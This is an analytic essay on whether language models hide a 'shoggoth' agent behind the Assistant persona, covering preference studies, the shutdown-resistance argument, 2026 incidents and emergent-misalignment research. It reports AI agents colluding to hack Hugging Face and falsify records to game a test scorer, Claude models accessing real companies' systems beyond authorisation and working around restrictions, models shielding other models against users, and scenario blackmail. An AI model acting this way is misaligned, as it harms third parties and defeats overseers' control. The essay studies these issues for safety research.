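Φ converts the result into a probability, with Φ(0) = 0.5 and Φ(1) ≈ 0.84. If the parrot has a value of 1, the alternative has a value of 0 and both have a variance of 0.5, the model should choose the parrot 84% of the time.

An inconsistent model might prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Choosing at random would produce such a cycle in a quarter of all triples, but in the largest models the rate was below 1%. Larger models also fitted the formula better, and Mazeika and colleagues could estimate the values from the models' activations. When asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named their highest-valued option more than 60% of the time.

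The Assistant might disown some of the preferences. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, though it may deny favouring any country if asked directly. This resembles a hidden aim, but people also have biases that show up in their choices but not in how they describe themselves.

*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeated the procedure with seven newer models, and the fitted values correctly predicted 94.4% of choices not used in the fitting. However, it also reports that preferred outcomes did not act as incentives for the models, although an agent that wanted an outcome should be willing to work for it.

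Other studies found that choices depend heavily on wording. *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models* (2026) gave 82 models two logically equivalent versions of a group voting problem. The models chose the same option 4.3% of the time in one version and 68.8% in the other. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) tested 30 models on choices involving different time horizons and rewards, and found their behaviour unstable. Mazeika and colleagues had found that GPT-4o's choices about delayed payments followed a smooth, human-like curve, but their main analysis left out models that did not produce a consistent curve.

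Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, asked six models to estimate what a person would pay for flights, apartments and hotels. If someone would pay $300 for one flight and $250 for another, a $50 payment should make up for taking the second instead of the first. The models' estimates often failed such checks by a wide margin. Because the models were judging somebody else's preferences, the results are weaker evidence about their own.

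The two sets of results are compatible. Mazeika and colleagues asked each question with the options in both orders and combined the answers, so a model that always picked the first option would count as indifferent rather than inconsistent. Combining many answers this way can produce an orderly ranking even when each answer depends partly on how the question is worded. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) notes that Mazeika and colleagues treat the remaining inconsistencies as random variation, and argues that the context in which people use a model reshapes its preferences.

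Even perfectly consistent answers would not show whose preferences they were. The questions are about what "you" would prefer, so the Assistant answers them. Mazeika and colleagues also had Llama 3.3 70B answer policy questions as more than 30 politicians and typical party members, and the answers separated clearly into left and right. So one network produced different preferences for different characters. The operating system view predicts this, but the result doesn't rule out a bias common to all the characters.

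### Do models fail in a consistent direction?

An agent pursuing the wrong goal should make errors that point the same way. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tested for this by splitting a model's error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Suppose the correct answer is 0. A model that always answers 4 has an average squared error of 16, all of it from bias. A model that answers 4 half the time and −4 the other half has the same error, but its average answer is correct, so the error is all variance. Hägele and colleagues call the share of error that comes from variance "error-incoherence". It is 0 for the first model and 1 for the second.

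They tested Claude Sonnet 4, two OpenAI reasoning models and the Qwen3 family on science and general knowledge questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety, usually with at least 30 attempts at each. The longer a model reasoned or acted, the more of its error came from variance. Even among attempts at the same question, the longer half were much less consistent than the shorter half, but about as accurate. When they asked Sonnet 4 about being disconnected, it responded differently almost every time.

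Larger Qwen3 models were more consistent on easy questions and tended to be less consistent on the hardest ones, though the second trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues expect the failures of advanced AI to look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

This is good evidence that most current mistakes are not part of a plan. But a person with firm goals can also give erratic answers to hard physics questions, and most of these tasks would give a hidden agent little reason to act. The tasks also had clear targets. Hägele and colleagues worry that where training rewards the wrong thing, consistent errors could come to dominate as models improve.

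### Which self does a model choose?

*The Artificial Self*, a 2026 study, tested what AI models identify with. The study offered six possibilities, listed in *This Is So Claude!*: the weights, a single running instance, all the instances together, the line of successive versions, the character, and the model together with its tools and surroundings. In one experiment, the researchers assigned a model one identity in its instructions and asked how much it would like to switch to others. The models expressed strong dislike for a self-contradictory version of the weights identity.

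A follow-up on LessWrong, *incoherent ai identities can also be stable*, added contradictory versions of the other identities and ran 4,200 trials with five models. On average, each coherent identity scored higher than its contradictory version. But when the instructions assigned a contradictory identity, the models on average rated it above all the alternatives in 36 of 48 setups. Most of this effect came from GPT-4o and Grok 4.3, which favoured their assigned contradictory identity in every setup. Claude Opus 4.6 usually noticed the contradictions but sometimes argued they were productive. GPT-5.2 rated a minimal description highest.

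Models can also be wrong about which model they are. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) found that researchers could often persuade a model that it came from a different company, and that its preferences then tended to shift to the new name.

A model's stated identity therefore depends a good deal on its instructions, though less so in some of the more capable models. This is evidence about how the Assistant describes itself, but we can't use it to determine whether anything lies beneath the Assistant. A hidden agent might have reason to answer dishonestly, and the addition example shows that a model's honest account of itself can also be wrong.

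### The coin that favours the Assistant

Marks and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether a model's aims persist outside its character. They wrote a message in which a user offers Claude Sonnet 4.5 one of two tasks, depending on a coin flip. The model is to calculate the chance of rolling a seven with two dice if the coin lands heads, which is among its favourite tasks, or write a program to poison a city's water supply if it lands tails, which is among its least favourite. The message stops just before the result of the flip, so the model has to continue it as the user, not as the Assistant.

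The model continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Marks and colleagues tried 50 variants, pairing each of five favoured tasks with each of five disfavoured ones and switching which task went with heads. Across these, Sonnet 4.5 gave much higher probability to the result that led to its preferred task, whereas its base model typically gave that result a probability close to 50%.

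Yet post-trained models mostly behave like base models when no conversation is present. Marks and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a poem about cats, but left out the markers that normally separate the user's turn from the Assistant's. The model treated the request as a line in a programming file and wrote the rest of the file. There are exceptions for very dangerous material. When Sonnet 4.5 was given plain text that began a set of instructions for making anthrax, it always changed the subject.

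Marks and colleagues explain how the shoggoth, narrative and operating system views could each account for the coin flips. The same reasoning extends to the router view and to the results with raw text:

| View | Why raw text looks like a base model's | Why the coin favours the Assistant's preferred task |
|---|---|---|
| Shoggoth | The network's own goals do not affect most raw text | The network has adopted preferences that match the Assistant's |
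| Router | There is no conversation to steer | The mechanism favours continuations that lead to suitable tasks |
| Author or narrative | The Assistant is not in the story | The network expects events to go the Assistant's way |
| Operating system, relaxed | The network is still mainly a text predictor | The Assistant's traits leak into other characters |
| Operating system, strict | The network is purely a text predictor | Hard to explain, because a fair coin should land either way |

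Marks and colleagues take the raw-text results as evidence against strong versions of the shoggoth view, because they see no sign of coherent goals in most text outside conversations. They take the coin flips and the anthrax example as evidence against the view that the model is a pure predictor. But overall, they think these observations are weak grounds for choosing between the views.

The coin-flip results meet part of the test for a hidden agent, because a preference persists while the network writes as somebody else. But the preference is the Assistant's, and if the network has merely adopted the Assistant's preferences, knowing the Assistant is still enough to predict what the network will do. The shoggoth view is worrying because the network's preferences might differ from the Assistant's, and this experiment found no such difference.

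The water-poisoning example may also have a simpler explanation, which is that training against dangerous text taught the network to avoid words that lead towards such text, whoever is speaking. Researchers could test this with pairs of harmless tasks, one that the Assistant likes and one that it dislikes. They could also have the coin determine what a human stranger does, in a text with no Assistant. If the coin still landed on the outcome the Assistant prefers, the narrative explanation would look weaker. The remaining explanations would be leakage and a preference of the network's own, which might produce exactly the same words. Telling them apart would require tracing where in the network the preference comes from.

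An agent that acted only in rare situations could pass all these tests. It would write as the Assistant in ordinary conversations and continue raw text much as a base model does. To find it, researchers would have to create one of those situations or recognise the agent's goal inside the network while it was inactive.

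## Is the monster malevolent or indifferent?

Finding a hidden agent in a language model would not tell us whether it wished anyone harm. The metaphor's monster, the shoggoth, comes from H. P. Lovecraft, who set his stories in a universe indifferent to people, and the best-known argument that AI could kill everyone does not require the AI to hate anyone. Still, most people who see a tentacled monster behind a smile probably assume that it wishes them harm.

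### What the shoggoths do in Lovecraft

In *At the Mountains of Madness*, explorers in Antarctica find a ruined city that winged aliens called the Old Ones built long before humans existed. Carvings on the walls record its history. The Old Ones made the shoggoths as slaves for heavy work and controlled them by hypnosis. The shoggoths were lumps of living tissue that could grow whatever organs a job required. Over millions of years they developed unstable minds and a will that "echoed the will of the Old Ones without always obeying it", a line quoted in *The LLM shoggoth meme is weirder than you think*. They rebelled, but the Old Ones won the war and went on using them. By the time the explorers arrive, the Old Ones' civilisation is long gone, but shoggoths still live beneath the city, where they imitate their makers' voices and carvings.

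Lovecraft gives no reason for the revolt. The same essay compares it to the malfunction of a miscalibrated machine. Others treat slavery as central to the story. Goujon and Ricci mention Elizabeth Bear's *Shoggoths in Bloom* (2008), about a Black professor who studies shoggoths and faces racism himself. They also mention a 2020 episode of the television series *Lovecraft Country* that likens the monsters to police officers who harass Black characters.

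If the shoggoths rebelled because they were slaves, they acted out of grievance rather than malice or indifference. People could make an AI with a grievance less dangerous by treating it better, but an indifferent AI would not care how they treated it.

Critics disagree about how far Lovecraft's prejudices shaped his monsters. Farrell connects the shoggoths to Lovecraft's racist fear that immigrants would overwhelm white America. But in a passage quoted by the writer Jason Colavito, Lovecraft's biographer S. T. Joshi says the evidence is overwhelmingly against a close connection between Lovecraft's racism and his alien creatures. According to Colavito, who disagrees, Joshi traces Lovecraft's fear of cosmic destruction entirely to his atheism. Colavito accepts that Lovecraft's conscious motive may have been cosmic, but thinks his views on race and culture unconsciously shaped the form it took.

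Lovecraft wrote in a July 1927 letter to Farnsworth Wright, the editor of *Weird Tales*, that all his tales assumed that "common human laws and interests and emotions have no validity or significance" in the universe at large. He added that a writer who wanted to convey something truly alien had to forget that good and evil or love and hate existed. By that standard, calling a shoggoth evil is a mistake, because evil is a human category.

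The novella does not keep strictly to this principle. Creatures that the Old Ones had wronged could rebel against them, which would be impossible with a universe that had no feelings. The narrator also comes to see the Old Ones as people. Some of them revive after millions of years, kill the men at an expedition's camp and carry off one of the bodies as a specimen. The narrator is horrified at first, but later exclaims that "whatever they had been, they were men!" and decides that they were frightened scientists who did what humans would have done in their place.

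The story's clearest case of harm without hatred involves the Old Ones, whom the narrator forgives, while the shoggoths remain monsters to the end. Using a shoggoth to represent an indifferent machine therefore draws more on Lovecraft's philosophy than on his plot. Farrell traces the meme's implied lesson to the plot, where he finds the suggestion that language models may be untrustworthy servants that will devour us given the slightest chance. He rejects that lesson and instead compares the models to markets and bureaucracies, which have no human-like purpose but can still seem like monsters to the people caught up in them.

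### Why harm does not require hatred

Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote the best-known version of the argument from indifference in a 2008 book chapter on AI and global risk. "The AI does not hate you, nor does it love you," he wrote, but you are made of atoms that it can use for something else. Similarly, people who build a road through an anthill don't do it out of hatred for the ants.

The first of the argument's two main steps is what the philosopher Nick Bostrom called the orthogonality thesis in his 2012 paper *The Superintelligent Will*. It holds that almost any level of intelligence could, in principle, go with almost any final goal. Intelligence here means skill at finding ways to achieve a goal, and that skill does not determine what the goal is. A machine could therefore be brilliant and have no goal except making paperclips.

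The second step is that some of the same means are useful for very different goals. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that, unless its designers took special precautions, a chess-playing robot would resist being switched off, break into other machines to copy itself, and gather resources without regard for anyone's safety. Each of these would help it win more games. Bostrom called this pattern instrumental convergence.

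Suppose an agent will succeed at its task 95% of the time if it keeps running, but there is a 20% chance that someone will switch it off first. Its chance of success is 0.8 × 0.95, or 76%. If it can disable the off switch without losing anything else, its chance rises to 95%. The calculation is the same whether the task is to cure a disease or make paperclips, and it does not depend on how the agent feels about the person at the switch. The result changes only if the agent also values something that disabling the switch would damage, such as people's ability to control it.

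We can make the difference between malice and indifference more precise by supposing that an agent scores each plan by

score = G + w × H,

where G is how well the plan serves the agent's own goal, H is how well people fare, and w is how much the agent cares about that. A malicious agent has a negative w, so it counts people's suffering as a benefit. An indifferent agent has a w of zero. Real models probably don't calculate anything this tidy, but a made-up example shows what each attitude predicts.

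| Plan | G | H | Score if w = −1 | Score if w = 0 | Score if w = 0.2 | Score if w = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave people alone | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Harm people to gain something | 12 | −5 | 17 | 12 | 11 | 7 |
| Harm people for no gain | 9 | −5 | 14 | 9 | 8 | 4 |

Only the malicious agent would rather harm people for no gain than leave them alone. The indifferent agent and the agent that cares a little both harm people when there is something to gain. In this example, the agent leaves people alone only if w is above 0.4, and w would have to be higher if harming them brought a larger gain. The argument from indifference therefore also applies to an AI that is mildly fond of people, which is more worrying than Yudkowsky's line suggests.

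### Would a model trained on human text have arbitrary goals?

The orthogonality thesis is about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, and it does not show that a particular way of building AI is likely to produce a machine that wants paperclips. The main objection is that language models learn from human writing. If the persona selection model is right that their aims come from the characters in that writing, those aims should be mostly recognisable human ones, including concern for other people. According to Goujon and Ricci, Scott Alexander argued in 2023 that Yudkowsky and Bostrom's theory no longer matched the technical reality of language models.

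Yudkowsky and Nate Soares answer this kind of objection in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that companies grow AIs rather than design them, so they don't choose what an AI ends up wanting. Training rewards behaviour, and many different goals could produce the same behaviour. They compare training to evolution, which gave our ancestors a taste for sweetness because sweet foods contained energy. People later invented sucralose, which tastes sweet but provides almost no energy. Similarly, an AI rewarded for pleasing its users might come to want something that only resembles pleased users, and if it became powerful enough, it could pursue that without needing real people.

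The evolutionary comparison also offers some support for the other side. People drink diet cola, but most still love their children, which is close to what evolution selected for. Evolution also had no way to train our ancestors on millions of written examples of the motives it favored. But human aims don't guarantee safety. People with ordinary ambitions seek money and influence and resist those who try to stop them, so the second step of the argument could apply to a model with a very human character.

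The second step also has a limit. An agent with a modest task gains little from vast resources, and if breaking the rules has serious drawbacks or is likely to fail, it may be better off accepting some chance of being stopped. The danger depends on how ambitious a model's goals are and how much weight it gives to people. We can look for evidence of both in cases where models have caused trouble.

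### What the agents in the Hugging Face attack wanted

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well AI agents could exploit weaknesses in software. Many of the agents had tasks that were unintentionally impossible. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

Two researchers from METR, an independent evaluator, and one from Redwood Research investigated at OpenAI. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concludes that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked. Stealing answers seems to have mattered less, because the agents could already produce the answers they needed but believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained them. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never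 set up such a check. The agents gained access to Hugging Face's servers, apparently found nothing that helped them fool the scorer, and mostly lost interest.

Nothing in this account suggests that the agents wanted to hurt Hugging Face. They knew the attack was unethical and outside their assigned tasks, but of the 533 agents that METR counted as active on their shared message board at the time, over 90% quickly joined in. METR attributes this to the agents' belief that the research would be broadly useful and to a general inclination to help their "peers". Some agents risked failing their own tasks to run experiments that would get information for the others. The agents gave much less consideration to the company they were attacking than to one another.

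The attack fits the second step of the classic argument surprisingly well. The agents looked for access, information, and ways to falsify the records of their own actions in order to get a passing score. Omohundro had predicted that a chess robot would break into other machines, and these agents did so for a goal about as ordinary as winning at chess. The first step of the argument isn't needed to explain the attack, because one would expect this training to produce agents that want to pass tests.

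The investigation's evidence about motive has some limits. The researchers relied largely on the agents' written reasoning, and they had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. The agreed scope also excluded whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, so we can't tell from this case how much harm would have been enough to stop them.

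### Would the models stop if they knew?

A better way to study motive is to change what a model knows and see whether it behaves differently. Anthropic did this in a September 2026 assessment of four incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real companies' systems during cybersecurity tests. According to the instructions, there was no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. Researchers reran three of the models from partway through the incidents with altered evidence.

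The results varied between models. Claude Opus 4.7 realised that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. When the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, it went ahead much less often. An internal research model stopped as soon as it worked out that its target was real, though in most reruns it kept going. Claude Mythos 5 was the most worrying. When the researchers made it clearer that the systems were real, it acknowledged possible harm more often but did not meaningfully change its actions. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

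A malicious model would have had no reason to stop when it learned that its victims were real. A wholly indifferent one would have had little reason to, unless it expected to be caught or thought that an unauthorised attack would not count towards its task. The simplest reading is that these models gave some weight to avoiding harm to people, but often too little to outweigh finishing the task. They look more like the agent in the table with w = 0.2 than the one with w = 0.

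The models' excuses also suggest that they are not indifferent to harm. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 repeatedly described its surroundings as a simulation despite considerable evidence against this. Other copies of the model, given the same pieces of evidence one at a time, were much more likely to recognise that the system was real. People also avoid noticing facts that would oblige them to stop. An agent that cared nothing about harm would not need to persuade itself that there was none. However, training could also have taught the model to write excuses that have little to do with why it acts.

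Anthropic called the underlying problem recklessness and found no sign of goals beyond the assigned task. But it was judging its own models, and it had already corrected itself once. In July it said that Claude seemed to attack real targets because Claude believed they were simulated. In September it said that it should not have made such strong claims based on the model's own statements. Mythos 5 was also more willing to admit possible harm when told that no outside observer would see its answer, so the model's statements about its motives depend partly on who it thinks will see them.

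### Persistence and a false police tip

Most of the problems Anthropic disclosed the following month were smaller. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude submitted sensitive forms on real websites, reached data it was not supposed to have, or ran commands on a server without permission. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic said the cases it found had minimal real-world impact. It called most of them "persistence", meaning that Claude "works around a restriction instead of stopping" when it cannot complete a task as given.

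Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports a case with a different cause. Anthropic had asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. One page was on a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, and the model filled in the form there to say that it might have information about a killing. No restriction blocked the model, and it seems to have followed its instructions without considering who would read the form. The site recorded the tip as spam, and it never reached the police, who later pointed out that such cases involve real victims and grieving families.

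A person who sent the police a false lead about a murder would usually be cruel, disturbed or trying to hide something. A language model can do the same because it was told to fill in forms, which is a good reason to be careful about inferring a monstrous character from such behaviour.

### Three motives, and where each one fits

The drawing suggests malice, although the artist said it did not necessarily mean the model was evil. But the label "RLHF" indicates that developers supplied the smile, so the creature need not have chosen it as a disguise. Some later versions are much less ambiguous. Goujon and Ricci describe a "Shoggoth GF" series that compares women to AI systems that seem to listen sympathetically but are really manipulative and toxic. An indifferent creature might also pretend to care if that was useful, but these pictures are clearly about bad character.

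The classic argument that AI is dangerous assumes a capable AI that is indifferent to people, or whose concern for them is too weak to outweigh its other goals. It also assumes that those goals continually require more resources or more freedom from control. Malice would make the danger worse, but Yudkowsky, Omohundro and Bostrom do not rely on it.

In most of the 2026 incidents, a model pursued a task that people gave it, or a good score on that task, by means they would not accept. Such a model can be indifferent to a particular victim, but unlike the AI in the classic argument, it has a familiar and, in these cases, narrow goal. Developers can also address this behavior directly by training models to stop when a task is impossible and by no longer rewarding them for getting around the rules. This might not work with an agent whose real goal was something else, since it could learn to stop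 during tests and still pursue that goal when it had the chance.

Some results don't fit this description. In a set of case studies on its Alignment Science Blog, Anthropic describes models that acted on motives of their own against a user's instructions, for example to protect another model or to steer a human coworker. In earlier experiments, frontier models resorted to blackmail and corporate espionage in invented scenarios, though Anthropic has since reported substantial progress on the blackmail tests. A model that protects another model against its user's wishes has an aim that the user did not give it, so trying too hard at the task can't explain its behavior. Hatred doesn't explain it either, and neither Lovecraft's letter nor the smiling mask would lead anyone to expect loyalty to another model.

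## When a model turns hostile, has a mask slipped?

People often bring up the shoggoth after a chatbot writes something frightening. They treat the chatbot's polite replies as a performance and the frightening one as sincere, just as we might think an insult shouted in anger shows what someone really believes. That inference is doubtful even for people. Applying it to a language model also means assuming that hostile replies come from somewhere deeper than friendly ones, although the same weights produce both.

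### Sydney's shadow self

The best-known early case is a February 2023 conversation with a test version of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, internally code-named Sydney. Roose (2023) describes in *A Conversation With Bing’s Chatbot Left Me Deeply Unsettled* how, over two hours, the chatbot listed wishes such as engineering a deadly virus, said it loved him and urged him to leave his wife. This conversation prompted the remark about "glimpsing the shoggoth" that Farrell and Shalizi report.

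The transcript shows that the chatbot wrote its dark wishes in response to Roose, who had more or less asked it for a dark self behind a mask. He brought up Carl Jung's idea of a "shadow self", the part of the personality that people hide and repress. Jung contrasted the shadow with the persona, the self that people show to others, and "persona" is the Latin word for an actor's mask. Roose asked the chatbot what its shadow self was like. It answered that it didn't think it had anything to hide, then that it might. Roose asked it to tap into that self and be as unfiltered as possible. It agreed, but added that "this is not the real me" and that this was just an experiment. The chatbot did not write that it wanted to be free, powerful and alive until Roose had made this request.

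The declaration of love is harder to explain this way, because Roose had not asked for it and tried to change the subject. When he requested help with buying a rake, the chatbot gave sensible advice and then declared its love again. In *The new Bing & Edge*, a blog post about the first week of testing, Microsoft wrote that sessions of 15 or more questions could confuse the model, and that the model sometimes reflected the tone of the questions. In *How to Understand Large Language Models through Improv*, McGregor (2023) compared the conversation to improvised theatre. Once a text contains an obsessive admirer, the text is likely to continue with more obsession. Roose suggested that the model might have drawn on science fiction in which an AI seduces a human, but added that we may never know.

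Marks and colleagues describe a clearer example of the same problem. They wrote the start of Claude Opus 4's private reasoning, including a phrase about being careful not to reveal "my secret goal of", and the model continued with "making paperclips". They find it extremely implausible that anything in Claude's post-training encouraged this goal. The network probably filled in the stock secret goal of an AI character in science fiction. A confession like this would look the same whether or not the model had a secret goal.

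### Hostility from bad code

An experiment from 2025 is better evidence for the monster, because nobody asked the model to show a dark side. Betley and others fine-tuned GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, on 6,000 requests for help with Python code, each paired with a reply that contained a security flaw and did not mention it. Afterwards the model gave hostile answers on subjects unrelated to programming. According to *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026), it praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025) reports that when a researcher asked for three philosophical thoughts, the model replied that AI should enslave humans. About one in five of its answers to a set of open-ended questions were hostile. Researchers call this effect emergent misalignment.

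Betley and others also trained models on two comparison datasets. One paired the same requests with secure code. Models trained on it did not become broadly hostile, so fine-tuning on code was not enough to cause the effect. The other kept the insecure replies but changed the requests so that users explicitly asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a class. These models did not become broadly hostile either, even though they had learned to write the same insecure code.

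In June 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* published *The Monster Inside ChatGPT* (Berg and Rosenblatt, 2025), an opinion article that treated such results as a look beneath the mask. Berg and Rosenblatt describe repeating the experiment on GPT-4o in twenty minutes, for $10. They asked the model more than 10,000 neutral questions about what futures it would like for various groups of people. The original GPT-4o always gave positive answers, but the fine-tuned one sometimes said it wanted a world without Jews, or a Congress of puppets under its control. Berg and Rosenblatt describe post-training as a friendly face painted on a shoggoth, and their experiment as proof of how easily the paint comes off. They argue that adding more post-training amounts to "putting makeup on a monster we don't understand".

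Their results don't look much like the wishes of one monster. The answers about white people ranged from calls for their eradication to white-supremacist fantasies, and no single agent could consistently want both. The model was hostile about Jews nearly five times as often as about Black people, and its image of mobs burning Jewish businesses comes from human history. Berg and Rosenblatt call the network an alien intelligence, but their statement that these systems absorb "man's darkest tendencies" describes their results much better.

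How easily a model turns hostile doesn't show which character is the real one either. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) took a GPT-4o model that had become hostile after training on insecure code and trained it on about 120 samples of secure code. Its rate of hostile answers fell to 0.1%. If a quick change proved which character was real, this one would prove that a decent assistant had been underneath the villain. It is more plausible that a little training could bring out either character.

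### What happens without the paint?

A more direct test of the face-paint idea is to leave off the paint and see whether the model is hostile. Wang and colleagues tested a version of GPT-4o that OpenAI had trained to answer every request and had not trained to refuse harmful ones. It gave bad answers to 7% of their test questions, mostly in a few narrow areas such as suggesting suicide to a vulnerable user, but it was not hostile in general. It became generally hostile only after they fine-tuned it on incorrect advice, and then about as hostile as the ordinary version became after the same training.

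That model had been through post-training for helpfulness, so one could argue that it wore a thinner mask. A base model should have no mask. In *Emergent Misalignment*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, Owain Evans, who worked on the original experiment, reported that base models trained on insecure code show the same effect and are even more hostile than post-trained models in the same test format. The effect therefore doesn't depend on RLHF suppressing something that later escapes. Their higher rate of hostility might fit a missing mask, but it would also make sense if a base model has no well-established Assistant for the bad examples to displace.

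If a mask had slipped, the model should also have lost the restraint that came with it, but this did not happen consistently. The insecure-code model refused to give a recipe for napalm, and Evans stressed, in comments reported by Futurism, that it had not been jailbroken (made to ignore its restrictions). It did, however, express admiration for the AI in Harlan Ellison's story "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream", which wipes out most of humanity and keeps five people alive to torture them. This combination fits a network that has started to write the Assistant as a stock villain better than it fits a monster that has just got free.

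### Where the villain comes from

According to the persona selection model, each training example is evidence about what kind of character the Assistant is. Suppose a malicious programmer would slip a flaw into someone's code half the time, and a decent one would do so once in a hundred times. Each flawed reply then multiplies the odds that the Assistant is malicious by 50. But if the user asked for flawed code to show a class, both programmers would supply it, so the reply isn't evidence either way. Marks and colleagues compare this to how praising a child for bullying teaches the child to bully, while praising a child for playing a bully in a school play teaches acting.

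Developers already use this idea in inoculation prompting. They add text to the training requests that presents an unwanted behaviour as acceptable, so the model can learn from the examples without learning that it is the sort of character who misbehaves.

Wang and colleagues at OpenAI searched GPT-4o for internal features that cause hostility. They trained a sparse autoencoder on the middle layer's activations for pretraining text, which gave them 2.1 million features. Using 44 test questions, they compared how active each feature was before and after fine-tuning on bad advice, and took the 1,000 that had increased most. They added each of these to the original model's activations to see whether it caused hostility, and subtracted the most promising ones from the hostile models' activations to see whether that reduced it. Ten features had strong effects in both directions.

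Wang and colleagues named the strongest of these the "toxic persona" feature. In pretraining text, it is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters, and in conversations it activates on jailbreaks that ask the model to play someone else. When they boosted it in an ordinary GPT-4o, the model answered like a comically evil character. Most of the other nine features relate to sarcasm or fiction, including satirical bad advice and fan-fiction dialogue. Among the models they tested, the toxic persona feature perfectly separated the hostile ones from the harmless ones. Its activity rose noticeably when just 5% of the training data was bad, before any hostile answers showed up in the tests.

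Wang and colleagues obtained similar results with reinforcement learning, which is informative because a reward is just a number, with no villainous text to copy. They rewarded OpenAI's o3-mini, a reasoning model, for inaccurate answers on subjects such as health and car maintenance. It became hostile more broadly, and its written reasoning sometimes mentioned adopting a "bad boy" or "AntiGPT" persona. They suggest that training had activated something the network already represented.

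Later studies suggest that the villain persona predates the training that turns a model hostile. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, examined four open models. Boosting a single feature made an ordinary model give hostile answers up to 62% of the time, and suppressing such features returned hostile models almost to normal. When they searched a million web documents for text linked to these features, they found recurring stories about villains and domination. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports extracting the relevant directions before the training that made models hostile, so the directions cannot be a by-product of it.

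So the same feature is active when the network reads a villain's lines and when the fine-tuned Assistant talks like a villain, and researchers can increase or reduce the hostility by adjusting that feature. This is the main reason to attribute the hostility to a persona. A hidden agent, as defined earlier, would keep the same goal whichever character was speaking, but this hostility appears along with a character's way of speaking and fades when researchers suppress that character. The second comparison dataset supports the same conclusion. Its requests included a harmless reason for wanting the flawed code, which changed what the code implied about its writer without changing the code itself.

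### One villain or several?

The persona account doesn't easily explain some findings. In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 32B on six kinds of bad example and asked each model whether it was more like an aligned or a misaligned AI. Models trained on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous advice about extreme sports chose the misaligned description at least 96% of the time. Those trained on insecure code, bad legal advice or bad security advice chose the aligned description every time, although they also often gave harmful answers. The insecure-code model usually identified its own harmless replies, but when it had to choose between one of its harmful replies and an alternative, it identified its own only 14% of the time.

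A model that does harm while describing itself as good could be interpreted as a monster with its mask still on, a dishonest character, or a network that has learned a harmful habit without changing how the Assistant describes itself. Weckauff and colleagues favour something like the last interpretation, because in a preliminary analysis the internal directions for harmful behaviour and for self-assessment were nearly independent. There also seems to be more than one harmful character, since Wang and colleagues found that different training data led to different kinds of bad behaviour. Models trained on insecure code were more likely to mention a desire for control, while those trained on bad advice were more likely to give users harmful suggestions.

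*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) considers another possibility, that the bad training both changes which character the network favours and damages its ability to keep characters apart. The paper proposes testing this by training on harmful examples while making the network keep answering questionnaires as its other characters normally would. If the Assistant still turned hostile, the hostility could be explained without the damage. Neither the damage explanation nor the persona explanation requires a hidden agent.

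### How a defender of the monster could reply

Someone who believes in a hidden agent could accept everything that Wang and colleagues found. An agent that plays the Assistant could play a villain equally well, probably with the same machinery. Finding the villain's feature shows which role the network is playing, but not whether a hidden agent is playing it. Soligo and others, cited in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, also found that independently trained hostile models converge on nearly the same internal direction. A defender of the hidden agent could take this as a sign of one thing beneath them all.

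This reply is partly right, but it undermines the inference it was meant to protect. If the villain is a part that the agent plays, the hostile answers are another mask, and neither Roose nor Berg and Rosenblatt saw what was behind it. The shared direction also has a more ordinary explanation, which is that models that learned from similar text would have learned similar villains. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) mentions a finding by Soligo and others that broad hostility is easier to induce than bad behaviour confined to one task. We would expect this if the training text contains many characters who are villains in every respect and few who are kind except when they write code.

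A better reply is that the hostility never really went away. Dubiński and colleagues retested the models trained on requests for insecure teaching examples. GPT-4.1 was almost never hostile on the standard questions, but when they wrapped the same questions in text about preparing materials for a class, 7.1% of its answers were hostile. With the class text, the rate for GPT-4o was 0.3%. GPT-4.1 models trained on secure code stayed near zero with either wording. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) reports a similar effect from a one-line instruction about teaching a cybersecurity class.

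Mixing in good data had the same weakness. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on data that was 90% insecure code and 10% ordinary helpful conversation, and fewer than 0.4% of its answers to the standard questions were hostile. When they told it to format its answers as Python strings, 25% were hostile. Further training on 10,000 helpful examples didn't fully repair a hostile model either. It still gave hostile answers 0.41% of the time under the Python instruction, about ten times its rate without it.

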